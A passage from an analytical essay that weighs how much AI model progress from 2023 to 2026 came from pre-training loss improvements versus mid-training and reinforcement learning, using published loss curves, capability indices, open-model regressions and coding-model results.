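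In these experiments, as in the arithmetic ones, reinforcement learning adds ability only when the model already has the component skills, occasionally succeeds on the training problems, and needs something it can't yet do reliably to solve them. This is often called training at the edge of competence. These conditions help reconcile Yuan and colleagues' results with those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models could already solve most of the benchmark problems given enough attempts.

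### From small models to large ones

Some of these findings have held up in larger models and on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. It compared reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with reinforcement learning that included joined pairs, then tested the models on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained with joined pairs |
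|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models also improved on longer chains than they had practised, as in the string experiments. But models without this training already solved 40% to 70% of the chains, so the results suggest improved reliability more than a new ability.

Shen and colleagues tested their scaling law on a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in that run. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher final score, and checkpoints with more training improved faster under reinforcement learning. The training text was much more specialised than ordinary web data, and part of it came from a mid-training collection,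 so the test supports a link between next-token training in general and later gains but can't separate pre-training from mid-training.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also started reinforcement learning from checkpoints partway through pre-training. This could increase the range of problems a model solved, but it did so reliably only when the data mix and the model's size had given the model enough ability for reinforcement learning to build on.

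The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over. Loss fell far faster with additional data in the chess models than it does in language models, which would change the best way to divide compute. Shen and colleagues warn against using their figures as predictions for language models. In the arithmetic experiment, the 1% exposure was about 100 million tokens, but 1% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run would be 150 billion. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

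Artificial problems also make it easy to find the edge of competence, because a researcher can add one operation at a time, whereas a software task may need facts, planning and dozens of skills that nobody has listed. But a leading model has seen far more skills in pre-training than these small models, so it may have many more combinations within reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest measuring the edge again as a model improves and adjusting the training problems to match. Their main experiments kept the range of problems fixed throughout reinforcement learning, so they don't show how far repeated rounds could take a model beyond its pre-training.

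## Which stage drove the progress of the leading models from 2023 to 2026?

Experiments on small models can't establish how much each stage contributed to GPT-5 or Claude. For years the public had little other evidence, because the companies kept the losses of their base models secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of these losses on 22 November 2026, as part of a proposal to limit development by loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in response on 4 December. Anyone can now check whether the base models improved at the same time as the finished products. OpenAI's base models mostly didn't improve alongside its products until 2026, when they improved very quickly.

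### Two records in different units

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives much lower numbers for Anthropic's models: 0.313 for the first Claude (March 2023) and 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024).

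That doesn't mean early Claude models predicted text better than GPT-4. Kaplan notes that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If a token averages three characters, for example, a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as 0.3 per character. The text matters too, because repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel.

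OpenAI also reports that writing out a chain of thought doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the base model's loss either, so this loss helps separate improvements in the base model from gains that came later.

### Large gains at nearly the same loss

The table shows the loss alongside two capability indices, Anthropic's AECI and Epoch AI's original ECI. 机器之心 took the losses and AECI scores from Anthropic's charts, and the ECI scores come from Epoch AI. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

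| Model | Released | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

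o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but no training in long reasoning, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's lower loss would account for less than one point of its gain. Nearly all of o3's advantage must have come from something that this loss doesn't measure.

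The result also holds on Epoch AI's index, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. On that index, o3 scores 18 points above GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scores 9 points above it. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap, so o3 was almost certainly stronger. The exact gains are less certain, because the range for GPT-4o alone is about 13 points wide.

The three Claude models gained 10.5 points in eight months with no reported change in loss. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering.

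Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, 26 points higher than GPT-4's 126. That gain is the best support for his judgement that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

### What the comparison leaves out

o1 and o3 spend far more computing power on each answer than GPT-4o does, so the 22 points combine the effect of training with the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. One can fairly credit post-training with both, because a model has to learn to use that many tokens well. But base models also improve when they get more computing power per question, as Karan and Du showed with power sampling, and GPT-4o's score doesn't include any such help.

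Mid-training is the more serious omission for the claim that pre-training and mid-training account for most gains. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and that loss might hardly change after mid-training on billions of tokens of worked mathematics. Yet mid-training of this kind raised Granite's mathematics score by about 40 points in the PRISM study. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what data o1 and o3 were trained on before reinforcement learning. If their base models were GPT-4o's with a good deal of mid-training on reasoning added, some of the 22 points came from next-token prediction. The unchanged loss shows that the base model didn't become generally better at predicting code, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced all the other gains.

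The comparison also can't settle how to divide the credit, because it includes the weaker base model with and without reasoning training but the stronger one only without it. Suppose OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as o3. If the gains simply added up, the result would score 159, with 10 points from the better base model and 22 from the reasoning training. If it scored 165, the better base model would add 10 points without reasoning training and 16 with it. The chess experiments make the second case more plausible, since a lower loss there increased the gain from reinforcement learning.

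GPT-5.5 comes close to the missing combination, since it is a reasoning model and, as Mowshowitz notes, its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI had continued to improve its post-training after o3, so GPT-5.5's score would reflect both a better base model and better post-training.

The choice of benchmarks probably favours reinforcement learning as well. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. Automatic checks work well on all these kinds of task. An index built from tests of translation, obscure facts and literary judgement might have put GPT-4.5 closer to o3 or even ahead of it.

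### When the capability indices sped up

If reinforcement learning drove the gains of 2024 and 2025, capabilities should have begun to rise faster when companies started using it on a large scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of attempts, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Neither date fits a change in OpenAI's pre-training, where loss moved very little until 2026. Anthropic's pre-training loss was flat from June 2024 to February 2025.

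April is five months too early for o1, though, which may be a result of how the trend was fitted. In a longer analysis from April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted scores over the following six months. The best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A line with a bend but no jump would have to bend before the jump to fit the points on both sides of it, so the bend could easily be dated several months too early.

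Another possibility is that reinforcement learning was already improving models before they wrote long chains of thought. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering, and it and its October update kept up with o1 on such tasks. OpenAI had certainly started by then, since Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the first convincing results of "RLSlow", the research project behind its reasoning models, to mid-2023. He describes the technique as "unlocking" an ability of pre-trained models to form their own chains of thought, which gives the base model part of the credit.

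The blogger nostalgebraist argues that each company's progress sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Companies adopted the method at different times, so checking each one separately is a better test than using one date for the whole industry. Epoch AI's scores broadly fit the argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored 130 in November 2024, and o1 scored 142 a month later. Anthropic's score rose from 134 to 142 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 135 that month, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 144 in April.

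However, these jumps all fell within about five months, and other changes could have spread through the industry just as quickly. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer arrived together. An experimental reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from January 2025, scored only one point more than the ordinary version. The small gain could reflect measurement error or an immature training recipe, but it suggests that adding long reasoning to a model didn't automatically raise its score by 10 points.

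One of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. A general improvement in base models should have helped on WeirdML too, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the other accelerations. It is weak because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

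### OpenAI's loss in 2026

The pattern changed in 2026. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has a loss of 0.761, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. If both models split code into the same tokens, Astra needs about 16% fewer bits per token to encode the same code. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, but METR left it out of the fit.

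overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss kept falling at METR's rate, OpenAI's unreleased model would have a successor at 0.70 in two or three months.

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different mathematical abilities, so a loss of 0.76 could at most mark the point at which mathematical ability appears in models with similar post-training. OpenAI's models at that loss had also gone through much more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, and the company connected the loss to mathematical ability after seeing the results. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

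### Is the break in the curve real?

Critics have several doubts about OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz reports one of them, that the published losses don't correct for OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokeniser has about twice as many different tokens, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model has the same knowledge. If the new tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 in GPT-4's units, and the fall since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01.

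A correction like this would give pre-training more credit for progress between 2023 and 2024. It probably wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, since both likely use the newer tokeniser. It also wouldn't remove the break in 2026, unless OpenAI switched tokenisers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests on code, and recent models have trained on a larger share of code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on text in general. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. The small size matters less than it might seem for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all of their losses together. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code represents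 other kinds of text poorly.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on Ord's worry. Ivanov measured open models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result was nearly the same whichever he used. This makes it less likely that testing on code is badly misleading, although OpenAI may have shifted its training data towards code more than the developers of these open models did.

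Release dates add another distortion that none of these corrections would remove. OpenAI finishes pre-training a model months before releasing it. If the company shortened that delay in 2026, its models' losses would seem to fall faster even if research continued at the same pace.

Another interpretation is that the measurements are right, but OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed scaling. GPT-4.5 fits this account well. Its loss in February 2025 was much lower than GPT-4o's, but the loss of GPT-5.2, at the end of that year, was back near GPT-4's. OpenAI evidently built its main products on weaker base models than the best it had trained. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, so part of the steep fall in loss in 2026 was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached.

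We can remove the effect of catching up by counting only new record lows. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the lowest loss among OpenAI's released models fell by about 0.034 in 23 months, or 0.018 a year. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year. Catching up therefore explains some of METR's sevenfold acceleration, but the loss still fell nearly four times as fast in the second period.

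Anthropic's record, an independent check, shows a milder change. Its models' loss fell by 0.034 between the first Claude and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 0.027 a year. Between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, which is 1.6 times the earlier rate. Even this comparison slightly favors 2026 because it ends with an unreleased model. Both companies' base models improved faster in 2026, but only OpenAI's record has a sharp break, as one would expect if OpenAI had been behind.

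### Did better base models bring the gains of 2026?

A faster fall in loss doesn't by itself show that pre-training drove the year's progress. The fall in loss sped up sevenfold, but 机器之心 reports that METR found Epoch AI's capability index hadn't sped up nearly as much. If a given fall in loss always brought the same gain in capability, both should have sped up equally.

OpenAI's own models improved less than their falling loss would predict. Loss fell by 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If scores had risen with falling loss at the same rate as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, Astra would have gained about 50 points over o3 on Anthropic's index. It scored 176.4, a gain of only 27 points, which includes any contribution from better post-training. The predicted gain may be too high, since GPT-4.5's 10-point gain also includes ordinary improvements in post-training. Points may also be harder to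 gain near the top of the scale. Astra's score may be somewhat low because Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations but its own in the best internal ones.

The timing of OpenAI's gains is better evidence for pre-training. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained about 5 points in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2, while its loss stayed near the old level. It then gained about 14 points in the nine months to GPT-6 Astra, going by the score of 166 that Lee reported. The first period is especially informative because o3 and GPT-5.2 both used long reasoning. OpenAI's progress seems to have slowed when it improved post-training on a base model of similar quality, and to have sped up again once the base model improved. Two intervals are too few to establish this, particularly because GPT-5.2's score is uncertain by several points.

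Anthropic's charts allow a closer look at 2026. These are its released Fable and Opus models and three internal models, in order of loss, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
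| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Unlike in the Sonnet models of 2024 and 2025, a lower loss goes with a higher score in these models, with one exception. From Fable 5 to the November model, the index rises by 16.4 points while the loss falls by 0.025, which is about two-thirds of a point for each 0.001 drop in loss.

Some pairs of models don't fit that rate. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower, which at that rate would be worth little more than one point. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the August model with almost the same loss. Post-training could plausibly explain differences of 3 or 4 points at a fixed loss. These differences are small next to the 16-point range in the table, so pre-training may well have contributed more than post-training to Anthropic's progress during these months. The table isn't enough to confirm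 this, because the models with lower losses are mostly also newer, and Anthropic kept improving its reinforcement learning throughout.

Other evidence suggests that lower losses brought real ability. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* that with better pre-training, OpenAI's models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Kaplan likewise cites OpenAI's finding that models complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. Because these improvements remain when a model isn't allowed to reason at length, they probably don't come from training in long reasoning, though other kinds of post-training could have contributed.

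Bigger training runs explain only part of the improvement in base models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, many far fewer. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed so much in recent years that total training compute predicts ability much less well than the loss does. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against compute instead of dates, which would show whether the company found better methods or used larger runs.

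"Better algorithms" may also include better data, and models already trained with reinforcement learning may have generated some of that data. A fall in pre-training loss would then be partly due to earlier post-training.

### An estimate from open models

Outsiders can measure the loss of an open model themselves, which makes a more systematic comparison possible. Ivanov collected 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to

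ECI = a + b · L + c · t

where L is the loss of the base model, adjusted so that it doesn't depend on the tokeniser, and t is the release date of the finished model. The constant c is the number of points that models gain each year when the loss of their base models stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

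Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as at the open frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Roughly half the improvement would have happened even if base models had not improved, as measured by loss.

That half cannot safely be credited to post-training, nor the other half to pre-training. Progress at a fixed loss also includes gains from longer thinking, distillation from stronger models, and any mid-training that helps a model reason without lowering its average loss. Developers with the best base models may also spend the most on reinforcement learning, in which case the formula would credit some of the gains from their post-training to lower loss.

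All 19 are also reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-off jump when reasoning models first appeared. Including that jump would increase the share of progress since 2023 that came without a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, an even split describes the period after early 2025 more credibly than either "almost entirely post-training" or its opposite, and it fits the mixed evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic reasonably well.

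### Cognition's coding models

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, starts from other developers' models and trains them further, so readers can use its published scores to separate the effect of its own reinforcement learning from that of all earlier training. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that Cognition trained from Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, September 2026) describes a successor trained from the newer Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had already put both Kimi models through extensive reinforcement learning.

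| Test | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning, which added about 5 to 6 points on many tests. SWE-2's lead over Cognition's earlier model, SWE-1.7, was often much larger. On DeepSWE the lead was 35 points, but Kimi K3 was already 31 points ahead of SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it. A customer who compared only Cognition's two products could easily have credited reinforcement learning with a gain that came mostly from the new starting model.

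FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, has scores for K2.7 and K3, each with and without Cognition's further training. Replacing K2.7 with K3 added 14 points before that training and 8 points after it. The training added 12 points to K2.7 and 6 to K3. Averaging the two figures for each change attributes about 11 of the 20 points gained in total to the new starting model and about 9 to Cognition's training. The training added less to the stronger starting model, perhaps because Moonshot's own reinforcement learning had already given K3 much of the same behaviour.

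Cognition's scores can't show how much of any gain from the new starting model came from better pre-training, because K3 also differs from K2.7 in its mid-training and post-training. They also can't measure the effect of the first rounds of reinforcement learning, which may bring larger gains than later rounds.

Pan and colleagues argue that the gains on K2.7 challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", because the model had already had so much reinforcement learning. In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning alone, again starting from Kimi K3, had produced much larger gains than SWE-2's. SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2, and 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 24.2%. Because both models started from K3, better reinforcement learning must account for the difference. Cognition's recipe in September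 had therefore limited SWE-2's gains to 5 to 6 points, and those gains did not show that K3 was near a post-training ceiling.

The model also improved outside programming tests. Its score on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, rose from 12.1% to 27.3%. Cognition says much of its progress in coding came from training for general intelligence and long tasks. Moonshot's own update, Kimi K3.1, beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 with 59.7%, but did much worse on FrontierCode 2.0, where it scored 19.9%. So what a model gains from further training depends heavily on what its developer trains it to do.

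*Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes the first model for which Cognition also did its own mid-training before reinforcement learning, starting from Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small. Together, the two stages raised the model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 from 3.2% to 24.0%, level with SWE-2, which is ten times its size. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they raised it from 0.9% to 20.0%, still behind SWE-2's 27.3%. Without a score from between the two stages, we can't tell how much each contributed.

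## Can the stages still be told apart?

For many recent models, even a score taken between mid-training and reinforcement learning would be weaker evidence of which stage produced a gain than it used to be, because the stages have begun to overlap. Post-trained models generate some of the text used to pre-train and mid-train later models. Researchers have moved reinforcement learning into the earlier stages, and some developers now use at least as much computing power for post-training as for pre-training.

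### Old models writing data for new ones

A model that has learned to reason through reinforcement learning can generate any amount of reasoning text, which a developer can add to the next model's training data. OctoThinker's Llama models, for example, got about 6 billion tokens of their mid-training data this way.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe a similar case in enough detail to follow each step. The researchers, who work at Meta, started with ordinary web pages and mathematical text. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, insert "thoughts" where a passage left its reasoning unstated. The original text stayed in place. They then mid-trained Llama-3-8B on 10.5 billion tokens of this expanded text, using plain next-token prediction on the text and the thoughts alike. Another copy of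 Llama trained on the same number of tokens of raw text. Finally, each copy went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond:

| Mid-training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Raw text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |

The thoughts raised Llama's score by 12 points before post-training. gpt-oss-120b wrote them, using skills that came partly from its own reinforcement learning. Someone comparing only Llama's own stages would credit those points to mid-training, because Llama had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

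Some of the 12 points probably come from practice at answering questions. Llama started at 1.2% on GSM8K and reached 40.8% after mid-training with thoughts, but Raghavendra and colleagues had brought the same base model to 46.5% with only 1,000 worked examples. Mid-training with thoughts also hurt a student that was already good, lowering Qwen3-8B-Base's GSM8K score from 90.7% to 63.9%.

An ability that reinforcement learning strengthened in one model can later be credited to another model's mid-training. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of proof once in 10,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to one in two. Its developer can now collect 10,000 correct proofs from about 20,000 attempts instead of 100 million. During mid-training, the next model learns from these proofs by next-token prediction, so it can write similar ones before it has had any reinforcement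 learning. Researchers will correctly find that its base model already has the ability and that its own reinforcement learning adds little, but the ability became common enough to teach only because of the first model's reinforcement learning.

This matters much less when the older model only rewords existing text. In *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pre-training at Arcee AI, says the company used web-scale synthetic data for its Trinity Large model, mostly made by rephrasing. He cites Moonshot's Kimi K2 as another large example. A rephrased page gives the new model the same facts in different words, and rephrasing depends more on the older model's command of language than on any method it learned through reinforcement learning.

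Some developers try to keep all text written by other models out of their pre-training data. According to Singh, Microsoft AI excluded synthetic data from the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1 and filtered model-written text out of the web pages it collected. If the filter worked well, comparisons of that model's training stages would be easier to interpret than most.

Within post-training, a model's gains can also come from training done on other models. Lambert describes a recipe that Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash and that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use. The developer trains a separate specialist model for each subject, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distils all the specialists into one final model. Much of what the final model gains from distillation may therefore come from the specialists' reinforcement learning.

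### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

The checkable problems that RLVR needs are scarce compared with ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) gets round the shortage by treating the next token as the answer. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes a chain of thought and predicts what comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares eight attempts at each position. Many tokens are easy to guess, so the researchers used a smaller model to find the uncertain ones and trained only on those.

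On the hardest tokens in the test, the starting model predicted 20.4% correctly when it answered directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 23.8% correctly. The starting model had already learned to reason about mathematics problems, but that didn't help it predict text until it had practised using reasoning for that task.

Despite the name, this training shared only the task of predicting the next token with pre-training. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned from R1's solutions, and the text was 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) object in *RLP* that because the starting model already reasoned so well, it is unclear whether the method would help a base model.

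Their own method, developed mainly at NVIDIA, replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a measure of how much a thought helps. For a context s, a thought c and the true next token x, the reward is

r = ln p(x | s, c) − ln p̄(x | s)

Here p is the probability the current model gives the true next token after the thought, and p̄ is the probability without a thought, taken from a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. If the thought raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the reward is about −0.69. Averaged over real text, the reward equals how much thinking lowers the next-token loss, so this is reinforcement learning with a reward in the same units as pre-training loss. The updates apply only to the tokens of the thought. Ordinary pre-training loss, measured without thoughts, could therefore miss much of what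 the model learned.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on a billion tokens of text, applying the reward at one random position per document. A second copy continued ordinary pre-training on the same tokens, and a third had neither. All three then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. These are their averages in mathematics and science:

| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Before post-training | After post-training |
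|---|---|---|
| No further pre-training | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Writing thoughts takes much more computation than reading text, so the researchers also gave ordinary pre-training 35 times as much data, and they report that RLP still did better. They say that the gains "compound" with post-training, but RLP's lead over the untouched model fell from 5.7 points to 3.2, because ordinary post-training supplied part of what RLP had supplied earlier.

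The overlap was much larger in the science results for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Its average score was 34.5% at the start, 57.3% with RLP alone, 58.9% with post-training alone and 64.5% with both. The combined gain was about 17 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In the usual order, with RLP first, RLP gets credit for 23 points and post-training for 7. Without RLP, post-training would have received credit for 24. Unlike the stages in the earlier invented example, these two partly duplicate each other, so whichever comes first gets credit for the shared gain.

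Tan and colleagues' "thinking mid-training" combines data from an older model with reinforcement learning before post-training. Llama first learned from the inserted thoughts, then learned to write its own through reinforcement learning. It read the start of a passage, wrote its reasoning and continued the text. gpt-oss-120b compared this continuation with the real one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched closely enough. Judging a longer continuation allows for different wording, whereas Dong and colleagues' reward requires an exact match.

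This practice raised Llama's average from 22.2% to 33.9%, and the usual reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then raised it to 38.4%. The total gain from the starting score of 4.8% was about 33.6 points. Divided by stage, 87% of the gain came from mid-training and 13% from post-training. Divided by training method, 52% came from next-token prediction and 48% from reinforcement learning. The two splits differ only in where they count the reinforcement learning done during mid-training, and both add the steps in the order the researchers ran them. The 52% also includes the benefit of thoughts written by gpt-oss-120b.

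The same paper also moves safety training, which developers usually leave to post-training, into pre-training. In another experiment, a post-trained model judged possible continuations while a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was still training on web text. The Llama model scored 96.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models continue text without becoming abusive, compared with 87.1 after ordinary further pre-training.

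### How much computing power goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 hours of processor time to train R1-Zero and R1 and create the fine-tuning data. This post-training took about 5% of the roughly 2.8 million hours used for DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was the starting point for both. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described the leading companies' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, reported that the companies were concentrating on expanding reinforcement learning, and credited it with major gains in ability.

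Cursor seems to have been among the first companies to use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), it disclosed that it had done so for its coding model Composer 1.5, after increasing the reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model. Singh says reinforcement learning also used more than supervised training in the later Composer 2.5, but Cursor's public description doesn't separate it from other additional training, so outsiders can't check this. He also cites an interview in which the head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory put pre-training and post-training at roughly equal shares for the final model.

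No published figure shows what share of Kimi K3's computing power went to reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes reinforcement learning for general, agentic and coding tasks and at several levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens, chips or processor hours for the main pre-training run, as 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out. It did disclose that it created 51,219,741 sandboxes, isolated computers in which the model can install software and run tests, according to 许 (2026) in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停*. That number indicates a very large programme of agent training, but it can't be converted into a share of computing power because it includes evaluation as well as training, and a sandbox may spend up to 98% of its life waiting for the model's next instruction.

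SemiAnalysis's later estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic put post-training with reinforcement learning at 55% of computing power by the end of 2026 and pre-training at 7%. Post-training therefore gets 89% of the computing power in those two categories. But these estimates cover whole companies, including the computing power that serves customers, and we can't tell from company-wide totals how much went into any one model. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research computing power at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments and other development work.

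Pre-training may also have grown even as its share fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold during 2024 and 2025. If the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by only that much from early 2024 to the end of 2026, the 7% used for pre-training at the end would be nearly 1.8 times as much computing power as the 67% used at the start.

### Why compute share is a poor guide to credit

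R1-Zero is the clearest counterexample to crediting each training stage in proportion to the computation it uses. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning took about 4% as much processor time as training V3 and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from about 16% to over 70%. A developer that uses 20 times as much computation on its next model shouldn't expect 20 times the gain, since Shen and colleagues' chess results improved only with the logarithm of computation.

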